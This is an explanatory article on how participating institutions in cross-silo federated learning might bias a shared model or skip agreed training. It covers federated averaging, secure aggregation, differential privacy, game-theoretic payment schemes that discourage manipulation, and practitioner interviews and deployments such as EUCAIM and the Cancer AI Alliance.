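# Malicious participants in cross-silo federated learning: biased results and skipped computation

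## How institutions train a shared model, and what each is trusted to do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not share. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting change to the model's parameters. The coordinator merges these changes into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind.

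In cross-silo federated learning, the parties are institutions, each with its own store of data (the "silo"). Banks can train a fraud detector together this way, and hospitals can train a diagnostic model, when confidentiality or the law prevents them from pooling their records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, also lists proposed uses in drug discovery and reinsurance.

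Because a hospital's records are private, no one else can check its share of the training by redoing it and comparing the results. In *Sok* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of methods for checking such work, Korneev and Ramon (2024) name two goals a dishonest institution might have. One is a biased result, meaning a final model that the institution has deliberately shifted in a direction it prefers. The other is skipped computation, in which the institution does less of the local work than it agreed to and claims to have done all of it.

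### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In the usual cross-silo set-up, which Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, describe, each round waits for every participant:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to all participants.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own data, for an amount of work fixed in advance.
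3. Each participant sends back its update, the difference between the model it received and the model it ended with.
4. Once all updates are in, the coordinator averages them and adds the average to the shared model. The next round starts from there.

The averaging rule in step 4 is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed and which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe as the most widely used. With k participants it reads:

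new w = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (nₖ/n) · wₖ

Here w₁ to wₖ are the participants' models after local training, n₁ to nₖ are the numbers of records they hold, and n is the total. Averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the updates and adding that average to the old model, because the weights sum to one. A hospital with twice the records gets twice the weight. With these weights, the participants' average error equals the error over all the records together, which is what they would minimise if they were allowed to pool their records.

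McMahan and colleagues set the amount of local work mainly through the number of passes each participant makes over its data and the size of the batches it processes. A hospital with 10,000 records that agrees to make five passes in batches of 50 must run 5 × 10,000 / 50 = 1,000 small training steps per round. The coordinator sees only the result of these steps. It may also have to trust the hospital's record count. In the scheme from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each party reports the size of its own dataset along with its gradient (the slope of the error with respect to each parameter).

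Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random values, but when they started from the same values, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every participant is sent the same model at the start of each round.

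The formula also assumes that the participants hold the same kind of information about different people. A bank and a shop that hold different facts about the same customers need a different design, in which they exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of updates.

### Ten hospitals and one number

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Ten hospitals of equal weight want to fit a single number w, say an average length of stay in days. Each hospital measures its error as half the average squared distance between w and its own records (the half only cancels a 2 in the derivative). The slope of that error is w minus the local mean. One gradient step of size 0.1 goes against the slope, so the hospital's update is

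0.1 × (local mean − w)

This is the simplest member of the federated averaging family, with one step per round over all the local data.

Suppose w starts at 2.0 and every local mean is 3.0. Each of the ten hospitals computes an update of 0.1 × (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.10. The average is also 0.10, so w moves to 2.10. In the second round, each update is 0.09 and w moves to 2.19. Every round removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so w is 3 − 0.9^t after t rounds and converges to 3.0. It reaches about 2.65 after ten rounds and 2.995 after fifty.

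Real hospitals have different data even when all of them are honest. If one of the ten treats sicker patients and has a local mean of 4.0 while the other nine stay at 3.0, w settles at 3.1. Researchers call such data heterogeneous.

### Institutions instead of phones

In the example, one hospital controls a tenth of every average, whereas a single phone in cross-device training, the kind that runs on phones, controls almost none of it. Avent and colleagues put cross-device training at up to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in any one round, and cross-silo training at 2 to 100 parties. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, also put the number of institutions within a hundred. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a range of two to hundreds, and Korneev and Ramon allow for "at most several thousands", which is still far fewer than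 the number of devices in a phone network.

The coordinator knows each institution by name and can address it directly, and the institution can take part in every round. A phone has no identifier in the system and will probably join only once, and Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the phones in a round to drop out. Because institutions are identifiable and can return each round, the coordinator can build up a history of what each one has sent, but each institution can also influence the model repeatedly.

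Korneev and Ramon assume that institutions own powerful computers, which matters because checking another participant's work also takes computation. The assumption is plausible when institutions are compared with phones, but less so given what Kuo and colleagues heard in interviews with 21 people who work on cross-silo systems. The organisations drawn to the method tend to have far fewer resources than the technology companies that run federated learning on phones, and they find the engineering expensive, according to the interviews. A national hospital group will meet the assumption more easily than a small clinic.

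An institution also has a reputation, and a court can hold it to account for fraud, whereas a coordinator can hardly penalise an anonymous phone owner who drops out or breaks the rules. Korneev and Ramon grant that this accountability may reduce the need for technical countermeasures, but they still want the calculations checked so that the parties can have confidence in the result.

### What secure aggregation and differential privacy protect

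Keeping the records on site does not by itself keep them secret. In the ten-hospital example, the coordinator knows that w was 2.0 and receives an update of 0.10, so it can compute the hospital's exact mean as 2.0 + 0.10/0.1 = 3.0. Larger models also leak information, though less neatly. Bonawitz and colleagues describe a phone keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word. A parameter gets a non-zero gradient only if the phone's owner typed that word, so the non-zero entries reveal which words the owner typed.

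Secure aggregation addresses this with cryptography. The coordinator learns only the sum of the updates, which is all it needs to compute the average. In the basic version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose hospitals A and B each have an update of 0.10, which they write in hundredths as 10, and they calculate modulo 1,000 (after 999 the count starts again at 0). They agree on the mask 437. A sends 10 + 437 = 447, and B sends 10 − 437, which is 573 modulo 1,000. Each message on its own looks random to the coordinator, but the two add up to 1,020, or 20 modulo 1,000, which is the true sum. With ten hospitals there are 45 pairs, and each hospital applies nine masks.

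If a hospital drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have the parties hold shares of each other's secrets, so that enough of them together can reconstruct the missing masks. The protocol also adds a second mask to each update in case the coordinator wrongly treats a party as absent. For 1,024 users and models of about a million parameters, the full protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as plain updates.

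The sum itself still gives something away. If nine of the ten hospitals subtract their own updates from it, they have the tenth. And the finished model can carry traces of the records behind it. Differential privacy deals with leaks of this sort by adding random noise, enough to blur the effect of any one person or party on the outcome. Formally, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

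P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one dataset for its neighbour makes any output at most about 10.5% more likely. Neighbouring datasets may be defined as differing by one patient's records or by everything one hospital holds, and the second definition requires a much more demanding guarantee.

A coordinator that everyone trusts can add the noise once, centrally. Otherwise each participant adds its own before sending anything, which requires no trust but damages the model more. Avent and colleagues expect that cross-silo projects will usually need this local form, because the other participants are the more likely snoops in that setting. They also note that its deployed uses involve very large numbers of people. Ten hospitals are too few for the noise to average out in the same way. Secure aggregation can ease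 this tradeoff between trust and accuracy, because each participant adds only a little noise and the coordinator sees only the sum, which carries the full amount.

Both methods protect honest parties' privacy, but neither checks what a party submits. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that all users follow the protocol, and their masks would hide an invented number as well as a true one. Cryptographers have other tools for making a participant show that it did its task properly, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data.

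### Who might cheat, and when

Korneev and Ramon sort the parties in such a system into four kinds:

- An *honest* party follows the protocol correctly, and the others trust it with sensitive information.
- An *honest-but-curious* party also follows the protocol, but it keeps a record of the messages and analyses them to learn about the others.
- A *forger* may falsify data and otherwise does as agreed.
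- A *malicious* party can depart from the protocol in any way it likes.

The others do not trust the last three with sensitive information. The labels apply to coordinators as well as participants. A forging coordinator might leave one hospital's update out of the sum, replace it or add an extra one. Much of the technical work has focused on this threat. Nearly all the protocols for checking the sum in Korneev and Ramon's comparison assume that participants are honest or honest-but-curious, so their guarantees do not cover a malicious hospital. In the example, such a hospital might send 0.50 instead of the 0.10 its data call for, to raise w, or send 0.10 as a guess without opening its records.

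These four kinds are defined by what a party may do. Game theory adds a motive with the *rational* party, which cheats only when it gains. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) defines the utility of participant i as Uᵢ = Rᵢ(θ) − pᵢ, a reward that depends on the final model θ minus a payment, which is zero in ordinary federated learning. Each participant picks the messages that raise its utility, true or not. The paper seeks a protocol in which, if everyone else reports truthfully, a participant that does the same ends up within a small margin ε of the best it could get by lying. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) applies the same idea to the decision to join, which a hospital does only if it expects the shared model to beat the one it can train alone. A defender only has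 to ensure that a rational party gains nothing by cheating, but has to make the cheating itself fail against a malicious party, which will try anything.

Korneev and Ramon's own view of institutions lies between the two. They assume that all participants care about their reputation and so will cheat only in ways the others cannot detect. Cryptographers call such a party covert, and a protocol against it only needs to catch cheating with a good probability. A covert party is more cautious than a rational one, which would risk exposure if the gain were large enough and the penalty small enough.

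This assumption seems reasonable for a hospital with a reputation to protect, but Korneev and Ramon offer no cases to support it. It also depends almost entirely on detection. Liability deters a hospital only if someone can later show what it did, which private records and masked updates make difficult. Korneev and Ramon advise against relying on good behaviour in real deployments, arguing that a protocol built to withstand malicious parties discourages everyone from trying to cheat.

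## When cheating pays for a hospital or a bank

An institution that cheats only when it expects to profit has to weigh the gain against the risk of getting caught. Researchers have mostly inferred the possible gains from how hospitals and banks do business rather than from observed cases.

### What there is to gain

A hospital or bank might corrupt a shared model to leave its rivals with a worse one. Sabotage for this reason remains a hypothesis, but participants in federated learning do sometimes compete. *Technical Report* (2024), which analyzes companies that train together while competing in the same market, gives the examples of hospitals that attract patients with diagnostic services and banks that attract customers with better fraud protection. A bank that corrupted the shared fraud detector and kept a clean copy for itself could advertise better protection than its rivals. *Free-Rider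 and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) points out that banks in the same region can compete for customers, while banks from different regions serve separate ones.

A participant may also want a model that suits its own patients or customers better than it suits other participants'. A children's hospital, for example, gains little from a model that works best on adults. A participant can have this motive without being hostile to the others, and whenever their data differ, it gains by biasing the model toward its own data. It is again unknown whether any institution has acted on this motive.

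A participant may also have a stake in a product or practice that the study evaluates. If ten hospitals jointly estimate how much a device shortens the average stay, a hospital that earns royalties on the device would benefit from a large estimate. Korneev and Ramon do not link the goal of a biased result to any particular case, so this motive too is hypothetical in the federated setting.

There is better evidence for the costs that participants could avoid by skipping work, but there are no documented cases of participants cheating to avoid them. Practitioners told Kuo and colleagues that the engineering expense includes setting up data pipelines and computing. Organisations also use different names for the same data field (one's "address" is another's "location"), and releasing a sample of the data to sort this out may take an extra round of internal approval. Interviewees also worried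 that participants with less data benefit unfairly.

How much a cheater saves depends on when it starts cheating. A hospital that has already cleaned its records saves only computing and some staff time when it skips a round. To avoid preparing the data as well, a hospital has to fake its updates from the beginning. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) focuses more on participants that start honestly and cheat later. It suggests several causes, which are plausible but not observed: a cut in the computing budget, new operational priorities, privacy concerns or a changed relationship with a competitor.

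### What there is to lose

A cheater usually needs a good model itself, but this is a weak deterrent when only one participant cheats. In a simple average of independent estimates, the expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of participants. If one of ten equal hospitals contributes nothing, the error rises from a tenth to a ninth of a single hospital's, or by about 11%. A participant that adds noise to its update may lose even less, because it knows what it added and can subtract it from the result. The model becomes useless to the cheaters only if many participants cheat.

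The other costs are reputation and liability, including whatever penalties the collaboration's contract sets. For an institution that cares only about expected money, cheating pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the probability that someone catches it, and F is the full cost of getting caught, including damages and lost business.

Suppose a bank could gain 100,000 by corrupting a shared model and would lose 1,000,000 if exposed (both figures are invented). The bank breaks even when the chance of detection is 100,000 / 1,000,000, or 10%, so only a higher chance deters it. At 5%, the expected penalty is 50,000 and the bank expects a net gain of 50,000, while at 20% it expects a net loss of 100,000.

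If exposure also costs the bank the original 100,000, a detection rate above about 9.1% is enough to deter cheating. False accusations raise the threshold. If an honest bank faces a 4% chance of a wrongful penalty, honesty costs it 40,000 on average, and the detection rate for cheats has to exceed 14%. Repeated rounds make detection more likely. If the rounds are independent, a 1% chance of detection in each of 50 rounds adds up to about 39% over the whole run, which would deter a bank that has to cheat in every round but not one that needs to cheat in only one.

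If the penalty were the same, skipped work would be easier to deter than a falsified result, because the gain is smaller. A 0.5% chance of losing 1,000,000 would be enough to offset the 5,000 a hospital saves in computing. But a court or a contract would probably set a much lower penalty for unfinished training, and with a penalty of 20,000 the chance would have to be 25%.

### A game between competitors

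*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when participants want a good model for themselves and bad models for their rivals. In the simplest case, participants estimate an average in one round of communication.

There are N players. In terms of the hospital example, each hospital has n records and wants to know the average length of stay μ in the population that all the hospitals draw on. The mean of its own records misses μ by an expected squared error s. Part of s comes from the limited sample and part from real differences between hospitals:

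s = σ²/n + σ⋆²

where σ² is the average variance within a hospital and σ⋆² is the variance between hospitals. Each hospital's utility is

(average squared error of the other hospitals) − λ × (its own squared error)

A hospital with a large λ cares mostly about its own accuracy, and one with a small λ cares mostly about hurting the others.

Each hospital is supposed to send its own mean, but it may instead send its mean + α·ξ + b, where ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance one, α sets the size of the noise, and b is a deliberate shift. Both α and b can depend on the hospital's records. The main restriction is that a hospital cannot use knowledge of μ, the true answer, that it did not get from its own records, which rules out a lucky guess.

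The coordinator averages the messages and sends the result back. A hospital that manipulated its message corrects the average for its own manipulation. It can then protect itself against manipulation by the others by mixing the corrected average with its own mean, which gets a weight β between 0 and 1.

Take ten hospitals with s = 1, measured in squared days, and leave out the shift b.

1. If all ten are honest and trust the average, each ends up with an expected squared error of s/N = 0.1. A hospital working alone would have an error of 1.
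2. One hospital now adds noise of size α = 5. The noise enters the average divided by ten, so it raises the other hospitals' error by α²/N² = 25/100 = 0.25, from 0.1 to 0.35.
3. The cheating hospital subtracts its own noise and keeps its error of 0.1. Its utility has gone up by 0.25 and it has paid nothing.
4. The others respond by relying more on their own records. If T is the error that the noise adds, the best weight for a hospital's own mean is β = T / (T + s(1 − 1/N)). Here that is 0.25/1.15, or about 22%, and it brings the error down to about 0.30.
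5. This β is below 1 for any finite amount of noise. The other hospitals still pay some attention to the average, so the cheating hospital gains by adding still more noise.

The same reasoning applies to every hospital. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium with finite manipulations, which means that whatever finite amounts the hospitals choose, at least one would gain by changing its own. If all ten hospitals add noise of size 10, each does best to put about 91% of the weight on its own mean. Its error is then 0.92, only slightly below the 1.0 it would have had without collaborating.

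This result depends on how large a lie can get. A coordinator would presumably notice a hospital that reports an average stay of 400 days. Dorner and colleagues also analyse a version with a cap on the noise. Without a shift b, every hospital then adds as much noise as the cap allows. With a cap of 1, about the size of an honest hospital's own error in the example, each of the ten ends up with an error of 2/11, or 0.18. That is nearly twice the 0.1 they would get if all were honest, but far better than working alone. So the collaboration can survive competition if something keeps the lies small, and robust aggregation, which limits the influence of outliers, might help.

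### Charging for suspicious messages

To make honesty pay, Dorner and colleagues charge each player in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average of all messages. The charge for player i is

C × |message of i − average message|²

and each player's charge is shared out equally among the other players. The coordinator neither earns nor loses money, and if all players are honest, each one's expected net payment is zero.

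The arithmetic for a single cheating hospital shows why this works. Noise of size α raises the other hospitals' errors, and with them the cheat's utility, by at most α²/N². It also moves the cheat's message away from the average by α(1 − 1/N), which raises its charge by C·α²(N − 1)²/N². The cheat gets a little back, because its noise shifts the average and makes everyone else look slightly more suspicious. That refund is C·α²/N². Cheating therefore loses money when

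C × ((N − 1)² − 1) > 1

For ten hospitals, C has to exceed 1/80, or 0.0125. With α = 5 and C = 0.02, the cheating hospital gains 0.25 but pays 0.40. Its best choice is α = 0, and the same calculation rules out a deliberate shift. Joining is also worthwhile if the others are honest and λ is above 10/81 (about 0.12), so even a hospital that cares much more about hurting rivals than about its own accuracy would join.

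The coordinator needs each hospital's message, or at least that message's distance from the average, and ordinary secure aggregation hides both. It does not need to know who cheated or what the true average is.

The proof also assumes that one unit of money is worth one unit of utility to every player. A hospital would have to put a price on its rival's diagnostic errors, and the coordinator would have to know that price well enough to set C. Honesty is not the only possible equilibrium, though Dorner and colleagues argue that the players would have little reason to coordinate on the others. They do not show that the scheme withstands collusion, and a group large enough to shift the average would reduce its own charges.

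In medicine, the hardest assumption to meet seems to be that no participant can tell in advance whether its data are unusual. A hospital that treats rare diseases can tell, and it would expect to pay in every round even if it worked honestly. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that such participants may stay away, although their data can be crucial to a model that has to work for everyone.

Where money is no use, Dorner and colleagues propose punishing cheating with less accurate results. The coordinator sends each hospital the average plus some noise, and adds more noise the further that hospital's message was from the average. The original theorem for this method had a gap, because the penalty does not deter a hospital that relies entirely on its own data and ignores the coordinator's answer. Such a hospital can add unlimited noise to its own messages and ruin everyone else's estimate without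 any loss to itself. Dorner and colleagues found the gap while using a language model to try to formalise the results in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The corrected theorem requires every hospital to put at least some weight on the coordinator's answer.

Dorner and colleagues extend the payments to training over many rounds. They prove that a rational player keeps its noise below a limit, whatever the others do, and that the coordinator can make that limit as low as it likes by raising C. The proof assumes that the error function is bowl-shaped with a single minimum and that players fix the size of their noise in advance. It doesn't cover deliberate shifts, so for trained models it applies to players who spoil a rival's model with noise, but not to those who steer the model toward a particular result.

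### The experiment on handwriting and tweets

Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped error functions, so Dorner and colleagues tested the payments in simulation. They trained models to recognise handwritten characters from FeMNIST, a collection of 817,851 examples by 3,597 writers, and to judge the sentiment of tweets. Each writer or Twitter user was a participant. In each of 10,650 training steps, three randomly chosen participants each sent a gradient. A third of participants belonged to a group that could add noise to its gradients, and the rest were honest. Without noise, the final models reached an accuracy of 86% on the characters and 68% on the tweets.

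Without payments, the noisy group benefited from adding noise. Noise of size 9 raised the character model's error by 0.042, and noise of size 5 raised the tweet model's error by 0.079. Both errors are cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit the right answers. When C, which sets the size of the payments, was large enough, the noisy group did best by adding almost no noise. For the character model, C = 0.00005 was enough to make noise of size 9 unprofitable.

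The amounts honest participants paid matter as much, because their payments cancel out only on average. On the characters, even with C four times as high as that, 90% of them paid less than 0.006 in total, about a seventh of the damage that the payments deterred. On the tweets, 90% paid less than 0.034 at the highest C tested, 0.002. That is more than two fifths of the damage from noise of size 5, so an unlucky honest participant could find the payments expensive.

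Dorner and colleagues also replaced the average with a median, which reduces the influence of extreme values. The median helped, but the noisy group could do as much damage as before by adding more noise, so the payments were still necessary.

The test resembles a network of phones more than a group of hospitals. Each step used three of the 3,597 writers, so each writer took part only about nine times. A hospital would take part in every round, and its payments would add up. The simulated cheats also aimed only to make the shared model worse. Real competitors would presumably care about their own copy of the model too, which should make them easier to deter.

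### A model for one's own patients

In the competitors' game, every hospital wants to know the same μ. But many institutions prefer a model that fits their own data, which gives them a reason to exaggerate even if they wish the others well.

In the earlier example, ten hospitals train a single number w. The tenth has sicker patients, with a local mean of 4.0 days against 3.0 at the other nine, and honest training settles at w = 3.1. If the tenth hospital sends three times its true update in every round, it counts as three hospitals out of twelve, and w settles at (9 × 3 + 3 × 4)/12 = 3.25. This lowers the tenth hospital's squared error from 0.81 to 0.56 and raises the error of each of the other nine from 0.01 to 0.06.

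Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, prove the general version for estimating a mean. A participant that amplifies its gradients by a factor a > 1 eventually multiplies its squared error by (N/(a + N − 1))². For N = 10 and a = 3, this is the same 31% drop. A larger a always brings w closer to what the participant wants.

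Cheating can benefit some of the honest participants as well as the cheater. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* gives an example with four participants whose ideal values are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, where the one with the ideal value of 2 has a steeper error function than the rest. Honest training ends at 1.25. If the participant whose ideal value is 0 triples its gradient, training ends at about 0.94 and its own loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88. Of the three honest participants, only the one whose ideal value is 2 does worse, with its loss rising from 3.69 to 5.39, while the other two do slightly better. If every participant can exaggerate, however, all of them can end up with larger errors than if they had all been honest.

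The same paper proposes a charge on the size of updates instead of their distance from the average. In each round, participant i pays

C × (|its update|² − average of the others' |update|²)

and a negative amount means that it receives money. When w is 2.0 at the start, the hospital with sicker patients should send 0.2 and the others 0.1. Honesty costs it C × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.03C, and tripling its update costs C × (0.36 − 0.01) = 0.35C. Exaggeration gets expensive quickly, but the honest hospital still pays something for having unusual patients. The paper's upper limit on payments also grows with the differences between participants' data.

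In the paper's experiments, three large participants trained together on handwritten characters, tweets and the text of Shakespeare, and one of them amplified its gradients. High enough charges made this unprofitable on the characters and Shakespeare. On the tweets, amplification brought little benefit even without charges.

Chen and Wang argue that earlier payment schemes for federated learning leave a small incentive to cheat in each round, and that the total gain from cheating grows without limit as the rounds continue. They propose payments between participants that keep the total gain finite however long training lasts, while the model still converges to the right answer. The payments sum to zero and need no coordinator. This could suit institutions that plan to train together for years and do not want any one of them to control the money.

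### Free-riding on a shared model

Neither charge discourages skipped work. When the charge is based on distance, a hospital that sends a good guess at the average looks less suspicious than an honest one and makes money. When it is based on size, a hospital that sends an update of zero pays nothing and collects from everyone else. The paper on the distance charge excludes informed guesses from its game, and the paper on the size charge excludes updates smaller than the true one.

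Economists would recognise skipped work as a public-goods problem. Everyone receives the shared model, including a free-rider that did not make the agreed contribution. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, model the choice that each institution faces. Institution n decides how many of its records, xₙ, to train on, and tries to minimise

ρₙ × (1/√(X·G) + 1/G) + Eₙ × xₙ + fixed costs

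Here X is the total number of records the institutions use, and G is the number of rounds. The bracket is an estimate of how far the model falls short of the best possible one. ρₙ is the value the institution puts on accuracy, for example the customers a bank loses when its risk model gets worse. Eₙ is the computing cost per record.

An extra record is worth adding as long as it improves the model by more than it costs. Setting the two equal gives the total at which institution n stops wanting to add records:

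hₙ = ∛(ρₙ² / (4·G·Eₙ²))

If the other participants already supply at least hₙ records, participant n supplies none. Otherwise it supplies the shortfall, up to the number of records it has.

Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 records each, and hₙ, the total number of records hospital n wants used in training, rises in steps of 500 from 500 for the first hospital to 5,000 for the tenth. In equilibrium, hospitals 8, 9 and 10 use all their records, hospital 7 uses 500, and the first six use none, so the model is trained on 3,500 of the 10,000 records. Hospital 6, for example, wants a total of 3,000 and already gets 3,500 without contributing. In general, the institutions that value accuracy least relative to their computing costs free-ride, at most one contributes part of its data, and the rest contribute all of theirs. The institution that values accuracy most relative to its costs always contributes.

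Institutions often train together more than once, because hospitals admit new patients and banks update their records. Zhang and colleagues therefore model training as an infinitely repeated game in which later costs count for less than present ones. They find agreements under which some free-riders start to contribute and every institution has lower costs than in the one-off game. Institutions keep to these agreements because the others would punish defection in later runs. In a textbook version of this threat, one defection ends cooperation for good. If a hospital would then save 10,000 by skipping one run but lose 2,000 in every later run, it does better to contribute as long as it gives each run more than five sixths of the weight of the run before. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the best such agreement reduced the number of free-riders by up to 99.3% and increased the data in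 use by up to 82.3%.

These gains depend on the other institutions being able to see who contributed. Zhang and colleagues assume that participants report their models truthfully and that the coordinator can verify contributions, for example with trusted hardware. The free-riders in their game openly train on no records. A hospital that promises to train on 1,000 records but secretly trains on none would escape the punishment. The repeated game therefore explains why a hospital would want to skip work, but it doesn't provide a way to stop one that hides it.

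The model also assumes that the institutions' data follow the same distribution, and it leaves out rivalry, which some of the research reviewed in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) includes. One study it summarises uses a three-stage game between organisations and their customers. In that game, strong competition combined with high privacy costs lowers profits and makes the shared model worse.

### Paying for contributions

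Recent schemes try to reward contributions directly, so they must measure them. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) lets participants adjust how much they contribute each round and weights their models in proportion. If one hospital contributes at level 300 and another at level 100, the first gets three times the weight. But participants report their own levels to the coordinator, so the scheme on its own gives a hospital that wants more influence a reason to overstate its level.

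A coordinator can reward honest participants with access to data instead of money. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025), the coordinator scores each participant's dataset with a statistical test and gives the participant a random part of the others' data, with a larger part for a better score. By the paper's formula, an honest participant can expect a value halfway between what its own data are worth to it and what all the others' data are worth. If those values are 10 and 90, it expects 50, so it has a good reason to join. But the coordinator has to receive the datasets to score them, and most hospitals use federated learning to avoid handing over their data.

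*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a payment scheme that needs no access to the records. It uses peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. Participants can label the examples in a public test set, or report only whether each model parameter should go up or down, and the payments depend on how their reports relate to one another. The analysis assumes that participants care only about their expected payment minus the cost of effort, and that they make either full effort or none. A hospital that agreed to make five passes over its records but makes only one has made a partial effort.

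## What is known from real collaborations

Institutions that already train together make little use of payment schemes like these. Kuo and colleagues found that neither the institutions nor the platforms that supply their software were actively considering algorithms to measure or reward contributions. The institutions instead rely on contracts and a coordinator they all trust.

### What 21 practitioners reported

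Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025, in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. Four worked for organisations that own data, ten for platforms and seven as researchers. Nine worked in healthcare and three in finance, while the others did general research or served several industries. Eleven talked about systems in use, and the rest knew only projects that had not been deployed.

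All 21 said that their projects run within established relationships and under legal contracts. The contracts cover matters such as the training protocol, the data each party should supply, who may use the model, and penalties for violations. Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract gives the other parties a legal way to retaliate after an attack but adds no defence against one. The option to retaliate gives the parties enough trust in each other to go ahead.

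Every deployed system had a single trusted coordinator that admitted members, handled contracts, merged updates and monitored training. The coordinator was usually the participant that led the consortium, so the party best placed to notice cheating often had its own interest in the model. One interviewee from finance said that outside organisations wanted to talk only to the coordinator, not to each other. In larger networks, an "inner circle" of experienced members made most of the decisions.

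Opinions differed on what to do when the parties do not trust each other. Another interviewee from finance doubted that people would want to depend on a single party forever and thought blockchain could help. A healthcare platform was not using any privacy-enhancing technology because its collaborations did not require it. Interviewees from two other platforms thought homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, required far too much computation for training.

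Networks admit organisations of similar size, ask each for roughly the same contribution and give everyone the final model, to ease the worry that participants with less data benefit unfairly. Only one interviewee had seen anyone estimate contributions in a real project, and in that case academics made the estimates on a system separate from the participants' network. The equal-contribution rule therefore seems to depend largely on what participants report about themselves.

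Kuo and colleagues also compared the interviews with the 200 most cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers focus on communication costs and heterogeneous data, while practitioners talked more about how few organisations know the method and what platforms should do for them. The comparison covers twelve challenges that came up most often in their area in either the papers or the interviews. These include competition between participants, but not corrupted updates or skipped work.

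Practitioners may still have reason to worry about cheating. The published interview guides include questions about how organisations establish trust and how much they rely on contracts, but none about whether a participant has ever cheated or sent a faulty update. An interviewee could have raised the subject anyway, but someone whose own organisation had cheated would be unlikely to.

The sample is good evidence that contracts and central coordinators are normal practice, since people in very different jobs agreed on both. It cannot show how common cheating is, because Kuo and colleagues looked for people with experience of federated learning, and almost half of them work for platforms, which have a commercial reason to present it well. Even if the eleven deployed systems were separate projects, drawn at random and known to be free of cheats, the true share of projects with a cheat could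 still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

There is especially little evidence on banks. Only one of the three interviewees from finance had a system in use, and that person's organisation had matched differently named data fields only internally.

### Joining a European cancer-imaging network

EUCAIM, the European Federation for Cancer Images, connects collections of cancer scans and clinical data so that researchers can search them and train models on them. Hospitals can hand their data over to a central store or keep them on their own premises as a "federated node". EUCAIM's *Onboarding Process* describes how a hospital becomes a node:

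1. The hospital applies to an access committee, which judges the scientific relevance of its participation.
2. It fills in questionnaires about its datasets and data warehouse. EUCAIM uses the answers to place its datasets in one of three tiers. Researchers can read descriptions of the data in tier 1, search for matching studies in tier 2, and run computations on the data themselves in tier 3, if they have permission.
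3. It completes an ethics course and signs a data sharing agreement. It also submits an assessment of the privacy risks, a report from its data protection officer and evidence that its systems are secure.
4. It converts its images and records to a common format and takes part in monitoring and quality assurance.

Much of this relies on what the hospital reports about itself. *EUCAIM’s Legal Handbook for Data Protection Officers and Legal teams* (Martínez Martínez, 2025) explains that the legal part consists of self-declarations, typically from the data protection officer, with supporting documents where possible. For security, EUCAIM accepts an ISO 27001 certificate, an outside audit or a report by the hospital's own head of information security. EUCAIM verifies some things itself, including anonymisation, cybersecurity and whether the data work with the rest of the network. If a hospital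 fails these checks or does not supply the documents, EUCAIM can delay, suspend or revoke its permission.

These checks mainly protect patients and the network, so a hospital could pass all of them and still return an invented update. The trade article *EUCAIM enables cross border imaging data use* also mentions activity logs and audit trails. These could later help establish whether a training job ran, if the hospital cannot edit them.

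EUCAIM also separates the hospitals that host data from the researchers who want a model. A hospital that only hosts data may not receive the resulting model, so it has less reason to free-ride than a participant in the usual arrangement, where everyone receives the model.

### Four American cancer centres

The Cancer AI Alliance is closer to that usual arrangement. Its members are Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch led its formation and is the coordinating centre, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024).

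Fred Hutch (2026) reports that the alliance is testing its platform in eight pilot projects. One is meant to predict which patients whose cancer has spread to the bones would benefit from early radiation. A researcher at Fred Hutch develops the model on the centre's own data, then sends it to the other centres. Each centre is to train it on about 70% of its de-identified data, return the result for merging, and then test the merged model on the remaining 30%.

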